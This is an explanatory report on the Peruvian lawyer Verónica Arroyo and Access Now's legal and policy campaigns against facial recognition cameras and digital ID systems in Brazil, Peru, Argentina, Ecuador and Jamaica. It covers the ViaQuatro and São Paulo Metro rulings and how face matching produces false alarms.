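# Verónica Arroyo on facial recognition and AI regulation in Latin America

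## Verónica Arroyo's work and how facial recognition works

Verónica Arroyo is a Peruvian lawyer who worked on Latin American policy at Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, while Buenos Aires, Lima and other cities in the region were adopting facial recognition. This software finds, compares or classifies human faces in images. Officials defended facial recognition cameras as a way to catch wanted people and make public places safer. Arroyo and the organisations she worked with objected that the cameras search everyone who walks past, and they opposed their use through court filings, information requests and a campaign for a ban.

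### Career and output

Arroyo earned her law degree at the Pontificia Universidad Católica del Perú, then worked as a legal assistant in a Peruvian firm and as a teaching assistant in human rights, antitrust and media law. She came to digital policy through youth internet governance programmes, which bring young users into debates about how to run the internet. According to *Verónica Arroyo*, a profile for Access Now's RightsCon conference, she was vice chair of the Youth Observatory, a group within the Internet Society, and co-founded an educational project called Embajadores de Internet.

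Arroyo's early writing was wary of regulation. *A youth view on the debates of the IGF*, which she wrote for the website of the telecoms company Telefónica, describes attending the Internet Governance Forum as a youth fellow. In it, she warned that regulators could hurt consumers by insisting on approving every "zero-rating" offer, a mobile plan in which certain apps use no data. She also doubted that governments should regulate ride-hailing apps, which in Peru had eased a problem that she blamed on bureaucratic rules. Her distrust of government agencies that understand technology poorly is broadly consistent with her later work, but her worry about heavy regulation is less so.

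Access Now makes policy recommendations to governments and companies, with the stated aim of keeping the internet open and protecting fundamental rights, and had representatives in 14 countries in 2019, according to Access Now and Jamaicans for Justice's *Jamaica UPR Submission* (2019). It also runs a 24-hour digital security helpline, and had been operating for more than 15 years when it announced two co-directors in Access Now's *Strengthening The Foundation* (2026). Arroyo joined as a policy intern, returned as a policy associate, and then became policy analyst for Latin America and lead on digital ID, according to Access Now's *Verónica Arroyo (Archived Bio)*. She probably became an analyst after October 2021, when press releases still called her a policy associate. The latest item under her name dates from August 2022, and Access Now has since archived her profile.

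The items Access Now lists for her begin in October 2017, with posts on a biometrics bill in Paraguay and a data retention decree in Chile. Data protection remained a main subject into 2019, when Access Now and the Fundación Internet Bolivia.org published a guide to writing a data protection law for Bolivia. The first item on cameras is a November 2019 post about three districts of Lima. Much of the list from then until April 2022 is about cameras, including items on the São Paulo metro and new cameras in Costa Rica, and a 2021 report on the companies that supply surveillance technology. The list also covers digital identity, starting with Jamaica's national ID bill in March 2021 and then the World Bank's support for ID systems that October.

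It is hard to tell how much of this is in Arroyo's own words. The list mixes posts with press releases, joint reports and coalition letters, and Access Now even put a job advertisement for a contractor under her name, so being listed shows at most that she had some involvement. Only the early article and her quotations in press releases and news stories are certainly her own words. From here on, this report uses "Arroyo" for what she signed or said and "Access Now" for the rest, including posts she may well have drafted.

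*Paraguay vetoes biometrics bill, but still needs better laws to protect data*, one of the first items, already contains much of the later case against cameras. In it, Access Now welcomed President Horacio Cartes's veto of a bill, passed by Paraguay's Congress, that would have required everyone to give a fingerprint to activate a mobile phone line. The organisation argued that the bill's supporters had no evidence that registering phone users helps solve crimes, since organised criminals would use phones registered to other people, and that a large fingerprint database would itself be dangerous. Even with good evidence, it argued, lawmakers would have to consider less risky solutions first. Access Now cited no study showing that registration fails. Its argument depends on the state bearing the burden of proof, so readers who think police deserve some room to experiment will find it weaker.

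### Digital identity

Arroyo's best-documented statements concern digital ID systems, which register a population in a database, often with fingerprints and face images, and let people prove who they are electronically. In Access Now's *Civil society speaks out on Jamaica’s dubious new digital ID bill*, she said that Jamaica's existing documents excluded some vulnerable people and that a new ID seemed "laudable", but that it could create "more problems than it solves" unless it respected human rights and the country's new data protection law. In September 2021 she complained that citizens would have no chance to refuse the government a piece of data, according to IAPP's *Jamaica’s National Identification System proposal raises privacy concerns* (2021). She was harsher in an Access Now press release that October. She called catch-all "Big ID" systems a bad idea, said they build structures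 for surveillance and discrimination, and told governments to ask first why they need one.

The Jamaican government had a real identification problem to solve. The Office of the Prime Minister of Jamaica's *National Identification System (NIDS)* promises a reliable way to verify identity and better-run social, economic and security programmes. Access Now's own *The Jamaica NIDS digital identification program* cited research that only 25% of adults had a valid driver's licence, 43% an electoral ID and 56% a passport. It concluded that the rest of the population had no legal identification. That does not quite follow, because the three groups overlap to an unknown degree, and the share of adults with none of these documents could be anything from zero to 44%.

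Lawmakers took some of the coalition's advice. They dropped the tax number from the system and brought the data protection law into effect first. But Access Now found that the final act still allowed the collection of up to 16 types of personal information and had no rule for deleting data the programme no longer needed. It also feared that a voluntary card would become compulsory in practice once banks and public offices came to expect it. In April 2024 a Jamaican minister was still assuring the public that the card was "voluntary, voluntary, voluntary", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Reforming digital identification in Jamaica’s low-trust environment*. That promise rules out a legal requirement to have the card, but banks and public offices could still make it necessary in practice.

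The criticism of the World Bank has held up less well. In October 2021, Access Now's *We need to talk about digital ID* accused the Bank of promoting Afghanistan's biometric ID programme, whose systems the Taliban had reportedly seized. Access Now withdrew a similar statement in an amended post, *Digital identity* (2022), explaining that recent funding had gone to enrolling people in the existing paper-based document. Yet the trade publication Biometric Update had earlier written, in *Digital ID a surprising, qualified success for women in Afghanistan*, that the Bank reported some success for Afghan women with a biometric electronic ID. The Bank's exact role is therefore unclear.

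ID databases matter for street cameras because facial recognition can identify only people whose faces are already in a database, and a national ID register is the largest collection of named faces a government is likely to have.

### From a face to a match

Facial recognition software searches a camera image for anything shaped like a face and marks where each face is. It then crops and straightens the face and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called a template. The list often has several hundred numbers, arranged so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates. To compare two faces, the software calculates how similar their templates are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and lowering it produces more false matches, while raising it makes the software miss more of the people it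 should find.

People use the same machinery for quite different jobs, and much of the legal argument turns on which job a system is doing:

- Detection establishes that an image contains a face, and where.
- Verification compares a face with one stored record to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner.
- Identification compares a face with many stored records to find out who it is. Police cameras that look for fugitives do this.
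- Categorisation infers traits such as age, gender or emotion, without naming the person.

Access Now's *Facial recognition on trial*, a post of June 2020, draws the same distinctions to answer a company that ran advertising screens with cameras in the São Paulo metro. The company said its system only detected faces and used no personal data. Access Now replied that the system also categorised passengers, and that it had to capture their faces, which are biometric data, before it could make anything anonymous. Biometric data are measurable data about a person's body or behaviour that can single that person out. The point that capture comes before anonymisation is strong, but calling the images biometric data is more open to dispute, because some laws define the term more narrowly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, counts only data that allow or confirm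 someone's unique identification. A company that guesses ages and keeps no templates can argue that this definition does not cover it, though it would still have to explain why a picture of a face is not ordinary personal data.

Categorisation has another weakness that better cameras will not fix, because a person's face does not reliably show their emotions or gender. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for reading emotions from faces, and Access Now relied on their conclusion that the science does not support products that claim to do this. People sometimes smile when they are not happy, and happy people do not always smile. Software that estimates gender assigns "male" or "female" from physical features, so it will misclassify many transgender people and cannot classify non-binary people correctly.

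### Why a small error rate produces many false alarms

Identification in a crowd has a difficulty of its own, which comes from how rare wanted people are. Take an invented example. In one day 100,000 people pass a camera, ten of them are on a police watchlist, and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. The false alarms come to

99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,

against at most ten correct ones. Even if the system misses nobody, only about one alarm in eleven is right, although the vendor could truthfully say that it clears 99.9% of innocent passers-by.

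Real crowds can be larger than that. Claudia Sheinbaum, then mayor of Mexico City, opened a monitoring centre with facial recognition at a food market, saying it was needed to protect the market's 500,000 daily visitors (Caeiro, 2022, *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*). At the invented error rate, scanning all of them would raise about 500 false alarms a day.

The 0.1% in the example is the chance of a false alarm against the whole watchlist, not the error rate for a single comparison. Confusing the two makes a system look far better than it is. Suppose each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match and the list holds 1,000 names. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent person matches at least one name is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An error rate that is tolerable for unlocking a phone would be too high on a station platform, so identification needs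 a much stricter threshold.

The cameras may still be useful to police. In the example, an officer who stopped people at random would find a wanted person once in 10,000 stops, while one who acted on the system's alarms would find one in every eleven. The harm each mistake does depends on police procedure. A hundred mistakes a day may seem acceptable if an alarm leads to a polite check of documents, but they are much more serious if it leads to handcuffs or if the same people keep setting it off.

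Systems also fail to identify people. Between 2017 and 2019, police experts received 776 requests to identify a face from municipal camera footage in Lima and resolved 28 of them, or 3.6%, according to *Guía de estandarización con especificaciones técnicas de las cámaras de video vigilancia*, a thesis at the Pontificia Universidad Católica del Perú. The experts examined recorded footage after an incident, so the figure doesn't measure the performance of live alarms. It does suggest that cameras may be of little use to a city if their images are too poor for identification, and the thesis therefore proposes standards for camera specifications and positioning.

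### What data protection law requires

A data protection law requires anyone who handles information about identifiable people to justify doing so. They need a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a statute that authorises the processing. Consent is a poor basis in a metro station, since passengers cannot realistically travel another way. Whoever runs the system must also name a specific purpose and keep to it, so that a database built to find fugitives is not used to list who attended a protest. The processing must also be proportionate, which means collecting no more data than the purpose needs, keeping it no longer than necessary, and doing no harm out of proportion to the benefit. In the invented example, that assessment must consider harm to all 100,000 people whose faces the system scanned, not just the hundred it flagged.

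Sensitive data get extra protection, partly because people can't change their face or fingerprints after a leak as they would a password. Every Latin American country that uses facial recognition in public spaces treats biometric data as sensitive, and some ban processing them unless an exception applies, according to the International Bar Association's *Navigating the complexities of facial recognition for public security in Latin America*.

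Brazil's general data protection law does not apply to processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation, and Peru's exempts government databases to the extent that public security requires them. A company that films passengers to sell advertising therefore faces the full law, while a police force that films the same passengers to look for suspects may face only part of it, even though the police can do far more to a person they misidentify. Derechos Digitales (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Chile, reports that Latin American governments mostly buy surveillance systems of this kind under policies of secrecy, which they justify by citing national security, among other reasons. Without the contract or the technical specification, an outsider can hardly argue that a system is disproportionate, so the first step in challenging a camera has often been to request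 these documents.

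## How data protection law was used against cameras in São Paulo and Lima

In April 2018 ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, announced platform doors fitted with advertising screens and cameras. Software from the US company AdMobilize estimated the age, gender and emotion of people who looked at the screens so that ViaQuatro could tailor the advertisements to them. The doors were in seven stations and affected about 350,000 passengers.

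IDEC, a Brazilian consumer rights organisation, sued on 30 August. It asked the court to order ViaQuatro to switch off and remove the cameras, and to fine it R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply, according to a brief by Instituto Alana (2019). Alana, a children's organisation, joined the case because the doors filmed children too. IDEC also sought at least R$100 million in damages for the harm to passengers as a group, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). Two weeks after the filing, a judge ordered ViaQuatro to stop collecting data and remove the cameras while the case continued, and Access Now reports that the company complied. The cameras had therefore run for about five months at most.

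Brazil's general data protection law did not take effect until 2020, so IDEC could not rely on it alone. IDEC also argued that the doors broke consumer law, which probably mattered a good deal to the result.

### ViaQuatro's defence

ViaQuatro answered that it handled no personal data. According to an earlier expert opinion by IRIS, a Brazilian internet research institute, the company said that it erased each individual's information as soon as it had added it to a database, that the combined data were anonymous, and that it used them only for statistics. AdMobilize also stated in its documents that the software only detected faces and could not identify anyone. This defence is serious because, if it was true, nobody at ViaQuatro ever learned that a particular person had walked past, and a tally of happy and sad passengers would seem hardly more personal than a count at the turnstile.

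Access Now filed its own expert opinion on 23 June 2020, in the last days of the case. Arroyo signed it with Daniel Leufer, a philosopher who was then a Mozilla Fellow at the organisation. It is one of the few long texts she certainly signed, although outsiders cannot tell which passages she wrote. The two worked from the documents that ViaQuatro and its experts had given the court, and did not test the software themselves.

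According to those documents, the camera sent live images to a program called MATRIX, which looked for faces. The program counted a "view" when a face pointed to within five degrees of the sensor for more than half a second. For each view, it captured points on the face and assigned it one of four age groups, one of two genders and one of seven states: angry, happy, calm, sad, neutral, surprised or disgusted. It sent the results to a server. ViaQuatro's expert said it then deleted the image and the points from memory.

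Arroyo and Leufer argued that if the program deleted the points after its calculations, it must have held them until then, so ViaQuatro had processed passengers' biometric data even if it never learned their names. They also cited a 2012 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators. The opinion's example of biometric categorisation was an advertising display that changes with the viewer's age or gender, which is very close to what ViaQuatro had installed.

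Arroyo and Leufer's argument that the system could identify people was weaker. A picture of a face with a time and place can identify someone only if somebody keeps it and has another picture or record to compare it with. They suspected that images might reach the server, and warned that someone could combine the data with the metro's ticket database, but they had no evidence that either had happened. They could show that the company had not explained how much information its templates held or how it prevented re-identification. Only ViaQuatro and its supplier could answer those questions, so it seems fair to count their silence against them.

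### Emotion and gender

Arroyo and Leufer relied on the review by Barrett and colleagues for their points about emotion. The review criticized researchers for, among other things, not accounting well enough for context and culture. Arroyo and Leufer added that software developed in Western countries might misread Brazilians in particular, which is plausible, but they offered no Brazilian data.

ViaQuatro had already weakened its position. AdMobilize claimed 80% accuracy in detecting emotion, but ViaQuatro told the court that all its estimates were of low precision and presented this as a sign that it could not be identifying anyone. Arroyo and Leufer replied that a poor result does not mean no processing took place.

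Data protection law applies whether or not software can detect emotions from a face, because the software captures an image of the face either way. But whether it works affects whether the intrusion is proportionate. If the software can't measure what ViaQuatro bought it to measure, there is no benefit to justify even a small intrusion. Arroyo and Leufer also argued that a wrong inference is no less invasive than a right one. This is true of the filming but less clearly true of the label, because a passenger whom the software wrongly counts as angry in an anonymous total loses very little.

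Their argument about gender drew on Os Keyes, a researcher in human-computer interaction who had studied the research behind automatic gender recognition. In Keyes's example of misclassification, a billboard switches to a dress advertisement as a trans man walks towards it. Keyes argued that more training data would not solve the problem because the software would still assign people a gender without asking them.

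Arroyo and Leufer then cited a count of 124 trans people killed in Brazil in 2019. The figure shows the danger trans Brazilians face, but it doesn't link advertising screens to the violence. Their argument holds without that link because passengers gained nothing from being sorted and, even by AdMobilize's own figure of 80–90% accuracy, the software got the gender of one or two people in ten wrong. Arroyo and Leufer concluded that selling advertisements could not justify the risk of harm.

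### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2021 Judge Patrícia Martins ordered ViaQuatro not to capture passengers' images, sound or other personal data without their prior consent, according to Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*. She found that the company had not told passengers what it was doing, and had not given the court the information needed to prove that it used the images only for statistics. She called its conduct an abusive business practice and awarded R$100,000 in collective damages, a thousandth of what IDEC had asked for. Global Freedom of Expression reads the decision as requiring consent for facial detection as well as facial recognition. On that reading, ViaQuatro would have lost even if its account of the software had been right.

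Arroyo welcomed a "cornerstone ruling banning facial recognition technology in the São Paulo metro". The ruling was narrower than a complete ban, since the judge required consent and her order bound only ViaQuatro. In practice, it comes close to a ban on cameras like these, because the cameras film passengers before they can consent and would have to scan everybody to identify who had agreed. ViaQuatro could still offer a screen that passengers choose to switch on.

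Arroyo also said that the case set a precedent that emotion and gender recognition involve biometric data. A trial court's decision doesn't bind other Brazilian judges, though they may follow it. It is also unclear how much the arguments about emotion and gender influenced the result. The reasons that Access Now reported concern transparency and consent, and a judge who has found that passengers did not consent doesn't need to decide whether software can detect their emotions.

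ViaQuatro appealed and lost. On 10 May 2023 the São Paulo appeal court raised the damages to R$500,000, according to Idec (2023), the latest known step in the case. That is about R$1.40 for each of the 350,000 passengers, which is unlikely to deter a metro operator. The interim order of September 2018 probably did ViaQuatro more harm, because it ended the project within weeks of the lawsuit.

### The state company's security cameras

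The state-owned Companhia do Metropolitano de São Paulo (the Metro) runs other lines and faced a separate lawsuit over security cameras. In February 2020 it announced a monitoring system for three lines costing R$58.6 million, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use*. A group that included public defenders and IDEC first asked a court for information about the system. A judge granted the request that month, Access Now reported in an item on Arroyo's profile.

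Two years later the group sued to stop the cameras. It asked the court to bar the Metro from capturing any biometric data for facial recognition and to award at least R$42.8 million in collective damages, according to Instituto Alana (2022). Instituto Alana asked to join this case too. The group argued that the Metro had no way to get passengers' consent, had not assessed the system's risks, and had not said which database would train the software. It also warned of racial bias, a serious concern in a country where 56% of people describe themselves as Black.

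On 23 March 2022 a judge ordered the Metro to stop using facial recognition. The company said it complied with data protection law and would prove this on appeal, according to Biometric Update's *Court orders suspension of facial recognition use in Sao Paulo metro*. The appeal court rejected its arguments in April. The order allowed the Metro to install the system but not run it, according to the Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo (2022). The court's decision also quotes a complaint that the company had still given no precise information about how it would store and use the data. The 2020 request for information therefore helped even where it produced few answers, because it put the gaps in the company's information on record.

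These decisions were provisional, and no final judgment is publicly known. The system may no longer be off, since the company has its equipment in place and could start quickly if a court lifted the order. The number of people the Metro scanned before March 2022 is also uncertain. Global Voices dated the system's use from early 2020, but that is when the company announced the project.

São Paulo's city government was planning a much larger system, Smart Sampa, with 20,000 facial recognition cameras. A court suspended the tender and then allowed it to proceed, according to Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023). The auction was rescheduled for 26 May 2023, about two weeks after the appeal court raised the damages against ViaQuatro.

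### La Victoria

In Lima, Arroyo's organisation, Access Now, took its case to a regulator. In November 2019 it reported that three of the city's districts had begun to introduce facial recognition cameras without consulting residents. Access Now and Hiperderecho, a Peruvian digital rights organisation, filed requests for public information. On 16 October 2020 Access Now published a statement calling on the district of La Victoria to protect people's biometric data. Its slogan, #NosVenLaCara, means "they see our faces" and, colloquially, "they take us for fools".

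Peru's data protection authority received a complaint about La Victoria the same day, according to the Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos' *Resolución Directoral N.º 103-2024-JUS/DGTAIPD* (2024). The justice ministry, which houses the authority, removed the complainant's name from the published file, but the text refers to a man, so Arroyo probably did not file the complaint herself. Power Law Africa's *Peru* attributes the complaint to Access Now and Hiperderecho, but gives the year as 2019.

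In February 2021 the authority asked the municipality what cameras and software it had, including any for facial recognition. Inspectors examined the system remotely on 16 April and concluded that La Victoria was not processing personal data through facial recognition. But they faulted the municipality for having no written procedures for deciding what each user of the camera system could do, or for periodically checking those permissions.

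On 14 July 2022 the authority fined La Victoria 1.84 tax units, roughly 8,500 soles or a little over US$2,000 at that year's value, for processing personal data without the required security measures, a minor breach. The authority also gave the municipality 55 working days to write the missing procedures. The fine had already been reduced because La Victoria by then had written rules for user accounts, though they allowed passwords as short as five characters.

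La Victoria appealed, saying that only staff of its monitoring centre could log in, that it kept images for 31 days, and that it gave them only to police and prosecutors who asked in writing. The Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos rejected the appeal on 2 December 2024, more than four years after the complaint, because these practices did not amount to the written procedures the rules require.

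The authority therefore never found facial recognition unlawful. Access Now's July 2022 headline, which announced a sanction for "illegitimate use of personal data" ("uso ilegítimo de datos personales"), suggests a broader finding than the authority made.

The inspectors found that the software was not in use in April 2021, but this is also weak evidence about whether it had been used earlier. The municipality of La Victoria evidently had the capability, since its own protocol covered the "existing" facial recognition cameras in the district and the system it had to document was AnyVision 1.24.0, from a company known for facial recognition. By the day of the inspection, the municipality had also known for two months that the authority was asking about facial recognition.

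### Lima's cameras since the fine

In July 2023, after the fine, Hiperderecho (2023) complained to the data protection authority about new facial recognition cameras in Lima, this time those of the metropolitan municipality, which governs the whole city. A law firm had asked the municipality for documents, including the rules for using the cameras. The municipality replied that it had none of them, only an "agreement of intent" that Mayor Rafael López Aliaga had signed with the telecoms company Claro. If that answer was accurate, the city had introduced the technology before it had any rules for using it.

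The national police now appear to use cameras in the way critics feared. According to Particle.news' *Peru Ramps Up AI Surveillance With New C4 Links*, an undated digest of news reports, 239 cameras feed a police command centre called the C4, and the interior minister wants to connect more than 3,000. The centre looks for wanted people by comparing faces with the photographs in Peru's national identity register, and officials credited its alerts with recent arrests. The Lima district of Barranco has also launched 115 cameras that recognise faces and number plates. The digest is weak evidence for exact figures, but if it describes the C4 correctly, police now search for faces in the street using a register that Peruvians joined to get an identity card.

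Outsiders still have few ways to check how well this works. Hiperderecho's *Vigilados en secreto* (2025) argues that "national security" gives Peruvian state bodies more room to watch people and lets them refuse to explain how they do it. Arrest reports alone can't show how well the system works, since they leave out false alarms and people whom officers stopped by mistake. In March 2024, Access Now published a guide for people whom police wrongly detain because of a biometric system.

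### Proposals for the law itself

A complaint like the one against La Victoria needs a data protection law and an authority to enforce it. Bolivia had no general data protection law in April 2019, when Access Now and Fundación Internet Bolivia.org published their guide to writing one, and it appears not to have passed one since. Costa Rica did have a data protection law, but Access Now warned in January 2021 that a bill there would authorise the sale of biometric data. The city of Alajuela had recently installed 195 facial recognition cameras, and about a year earlier there had been a scandal over a presidential data unit's use of confidential information. Four days after the warning, Access Now publicised a proposal for a modern data protection law. It is unclear what became of either bill, or how Alajuela uses its cameras today. Access Now had identified a real weakness in relying on data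 protection law, because a legislature can authorise by statute what a court would otherwise forbid.

### Consent, paperwork and proportionality

ViaQuatro was easy to challenge under data protection law because it needed passengers' consent to use their data for advertising and had not asked for it. Police looking for a fugitive can instead cite a public duty, and the security exemptions in Brazilian and Peruvian law may free them from many of the rules that ViaQuatro broke.

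Claims about missing documents are worth bringing against public bodies too. Rules about who may search a camera system make it harder for an employee to look up a neighbour or a former partner, and the Metro's failure to explain itself helped win an order against it. But a public body can remedy the failure by writing the documents. Once La Victoria had a procedure for user permissions, the authority's decision would not have stopped it from switching on facial recognition.

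Proportionality is harder to satisfy with paperwork. Even if a municipality documents its system carefully, a regulator could decide that finding a few wanted people does not justify scanning everyone in a street. Peru's authority did not have to decide this in La Victoria, because its inspectors had concluded that the software was not in use.

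## The 2021 report on imported surveillance technology

The AnyVision software in La Victoria came from an Israeli company. In August 2021 Access Now and three partners published *Surveillance Tech in Latin America: Made Abroad, Deployed at Home*, a study of the firms that sell surveillance technology in Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador. Arroyo and her colleague Gaspar Pisanu wrote it with ten authors from the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) in Argentina, the Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (LAPIN) in Brazil and LaLibre.net in Ecuador.

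In the Portuguese edition, *Tecnologia de vigilância na América Latina* (Pisanu, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), each partner signed the case study on its own country. The company profiles and the recommendations have no separate byline. Access Now probably wrote most of them, but outsiders can't tell which passages are Arroyo's.

### How the researchers worked

In the last three months of 2020, each organisation searched procurement records, official statements and press reports, filed information requests, and interviewed officials, journalists and the few company representatives who agreed to talk. The partners then described the law and the use of surveillance in each country. Finally, the team compared the suppliers' business models and their human rights records around the world.

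Governments gave the researchers little information. LAPIN sent 33 information requests in Brazil and got answers to most, but the answers were generic. Argentina's Mendoza province named its vendors but withheld the technical specifications, saying that these affected public security. Companies were even harder to reach, especially when a government had bought through a local reseller and the contract didn't name the manufacturer.

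The team chose companies that had a large market share, sold something especially dangerous, or had enough public information available to study. This is a sensible way to find bad cases, but it can't show how typical they are. Access Now's English summary, *Surveillance Tech in Latin America*, states that most of the biometric surveillance technology in the region comes from Asia, Europe and the United States. This is plausible, but the researchers looked at only three countries and did not count every purchase in them. They also covered much more than facial recognition. For example, Cellebrite, which has one of the longest profiles, sells tools for extracting data from phones.

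### Three purchases

In December 2017 Argentina's airport police signed a contract worth about US$48,000 with RC International, a local reseller of AnyVision, for four facial recognition licences, four cameras and a server that could compare faces with a register of 2.5 million. A year later they paid about US$54,000 for five more licences and better processing. Both contracts were awarded without competing bids. The records did not show whose software was running at Ezeiza, the main international airport of Buenos Aires, but a manager at RC International confirmed in July 2020 that the police had used AnyVision there for two years.

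For roughly US$100,000, a police force could search for about 2.5 million people, more than live in most cities. A register of that size makes false matches much more likely. If the police filled it and the software made only one false match per million comparisons, an innocent traveller would match 2.5 names on average. The airport police may have loaded a far shorter list, but the contracts do not show how long it was.

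In Ecuador, the city of Guayaquil bought 100 cameras with facial recognition for security at schools and colleges. The technology came from Verint, a US company with about half its staff in Israel, through the distributor Unión Eléctrica. The city paid US$2,569,906, which also covered storage, licences, loudspeakers and services. In 2020 the authorities connected the cameras to ECU911, the national emergency and surveillance network, which has much wider uses than school security.

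The government of Rafael Correa set up ECU911 in 2010 to route all emergency calls through one number and link video monitoring centres across the country. LaLibre estimated that ECU911 controlled more than 6,600 cameras by late 2020, after it absorbed the municipal systems of Quito and Guayaquil. In April 2019 Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, said that officials had used ECU911 to spy on political opponents and on citizens the government wanted to coerce. Moreno had fallen out with Correa and was not a neutral source, but *The New York Times* reported the same month that 4,300 of the cameras were used for intelligence work without any regulation. As LaLibre relays them, neither account shows that facial recognition was used. ECU911 told LaLibre that none of its cameras were capable of facial recognition, but several of its own announcements contradict this.

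The researchers could not establish who wrote the facial recognition algorithm that Buenos Aires uses to look for fugitives. The city hired Danaide, an Argentine company, and confirmed that the licensed software was called UltraIP, but refused to say whether Danaide had developed the algorithm. ADC and its partners found UltraIP listed as a partner on the Russian website of NTechLab, which makes a program called FindFace. The listing is good evidence of a business relationship, but weaker evidence that the city's system uses FindFace. Error rates differ between algorithms, and people outside the city government cannot look up independent tests of the product without knowing which one it is.

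### SIBIOS

SIBIOS, Argentina's federal biometric identification system for security, is central to ADC's case study. The government created it by decree in 2011, joining the records of the Federal Police to those of the national civil registry. Since 2009 the registry had been collecting fingerprints, palm prints and face photographs from every citizen and from everyone who entered the country. Provinces signed agreements that let their police search and update the system. In 2017 another decree opened it to any national or provincial executive or judicial body, and to the city of Buenos Aires. Users can search the system without a warrant.

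Argentina's police can therefore search photographs that people gave the state to get an identity card, as Peru's police reportedly do. The demand came from Argentina's own government, which created SIBIOS by decree and bought the parts from companies in several countries. The French company Morpho, now IDEMIA, installed the security ministry's fingerprint system, and Japan's NEC has supplied the civil registry since 2006. Not all the suppliers were from rich countries. In 2015, the interior ministry contracted to buy biometric software from DATYS, a Cuban state company, for US$1.08 million plus US$180,000 a year for support.

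*Made abroad, deployed at home*, Access Now's press release for the report, overstated one finding by describing SIBIOS as the infrastructure for other tools, including surveillance balloons in Buenos Aires and thermal cameras in airports. A thermal camera that checks for fever doesn't need SIBIOS. ADC listed the balloon among technologies that the government had added besides biometrics, and described no connection between it and SIBIOS.

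### Free equipment in Brazil

Some Brazilian cities got their systems as gifts. In 2019 the Chinese company Dahua gave the city of Mogi das Cruzes facial recognition cameras, vehicle monitoring equipment and drones to try out at a religious festival that draws about 200,000 people. Police built a database of wanted people and lost children, using pictures from social media profiles. Huawei donated equipment to Campinas for an "open laboratory" of smart city technology. In São Paulo, Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and ZTE gave at least R$8.5 million to a municipal camera programme, which installed at least 4,000 cameras. It is unclear whether those cameras could recognise faces.

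Pisanu and colleagues argued that the companies were using the public as a test population and donating equipment to gain a foothold in the market. The first charge is fair for Mogi das Cruzes and Campinas, where testing was the declared purpose and nobody asked passers-by for consent. The second is a reasonable inference about motives, since a city that has trained its police on one company's equipment has a reason to buy more of it. A gift also lets officials skip the tender, during which rivals, journalists or a court might examine the terms.

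LAPIN wrote that it had found no Brazilian authority using the traditional system of open tenders. However, according to the same report, the São Paulo metro chose Johnson Controls, a company based in Ireland, through an international tender.

The trials produced few arrests for the number of faces scanned:

| Event | Face images captured | Arrests or detentions | Images per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
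| Rio de Janeiro carnival, 2019 | about 3 million | 10 | 300,000 |
| Salvador carnival, 2020 | 4.3 million | 42 | about 102,000 |
| Feira de Santana street carnival, 2019 | 1.3 million | 33 | about 39,000 |

Few people in a carnival crowd are wanted, and some of those arrested may have been dangerous, so a low yield does not prove that the system failed. Judging it also requires the number of false alarms, which the authorities did not give LAPIN. The press reported two mistakes in Rio in July 2019, and in one of them police held a man for several days before they noticed. A Brazilian research network also found that, of 42 people in facial recognition cases whose race was recorded, 38 were Black. That could come from biased software, the make-up of the list of wanted people, or where police put the cameras, and the count does not show which.

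### Why governments buy

Arroyo explained in the press release that a region which embraces techno-solutionism had become "an ideal client for international companies to unload rights-harming technology". Techno-solutionism means treating technology purchases as the solution to social problems such as crime. According to the report, people who are afraid of crime demand an answer from politicians, politicians offer cameras, and most of the media report the purchase as progress without asking for proof that the cameras work. Companies then profit from a market in which neither officials nor the public understand the product.

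In an interview with Global Voices, a LaLibre researcher described a "messianic idea about technology". She gave the example of Shushufindi, an oil town in the Ecuadorian Amazon that she thought had an absurd number of cameras for its population.

ADC cites a University of Buenos Aires survey in which nine in ten people thought it fairly or very likely that they would soon be victims of a crime. The think tank Chatham House points out that Argentina's murder rate is comparable to that of the United States, so people there fear crime more than the danger warrants. It's harder to call the fear exaggerated in Brazil, which had 57,956 homicides in 2018, or 27.8 per 100,000 people. A mayor who wants to do something about that is responding to more than camera vendors' sales pitches.

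Officials also sought out these systems. Gerardo Morales, governor of the Argentine province of Jujuy, agreed a US$30 million deal with ZTE for cameras, monitoring centres and telecoms, partly financed by a loan from a bank in Hong Kong, and promised that Jujuy would be as safe as China. Brazilian officials told LAPIN they preferred Chinese equipment for its price. According to the trade publication IPVM, an average Hikvision camera cost about US$37, compared with US$372 for one from the Swedish company Axis. "Unload" is therefore the weakest word in Arroyo's sentence, because it suggests that buyers didn't really want the goods. Caeiro gives a more balanced account, citing fear of crime, skilful outreach by companies and techno-solutionism.

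"Techno-solutionism" may also be the wrong term for some buyers' motives, because it implies that officials believe the cameras will work. ADC traces the trend to 2008, when local governments began using cameras to support their political campaigns, and a politician can gain from being seen to act whether or not crime falls. Argentina's transport minister, welcoming facial recognition on the railways in 2019, said that 82% of passengers already felt safe on trains. If Moreno was right about ECU911, some officials wanted surveillance for its own sake. Better evidence about effectiveness might change the minds of officials who sincerely believe in the cameras, but it would do little to stop those who want political gain or surveillance itself.

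Domestic demand limits what pressure on suppliers can achieve, because another company can take the place of one that withdraws. In the Brazilian city of Campina Grande, Hikvision replaced the British company Facewatch in 2020, and the facial recognition project continued.

### The pandemic

Covid-19 gave governments a reason other than crime to buy surveillance technology. In April 2020 Access Now published recommendations on privacy during the pandemic, Massé's *Recomendaciones para la protección de la privacidad y los datos* (2020), which urged caution with measures that restrict rights, despite the emergency. The organisation thanked 15 colleagues, including Arroyo, for contributing. On 29 May it published a post under her name on its website about surveillance technologies for controlling Covid-19 in Latin America.

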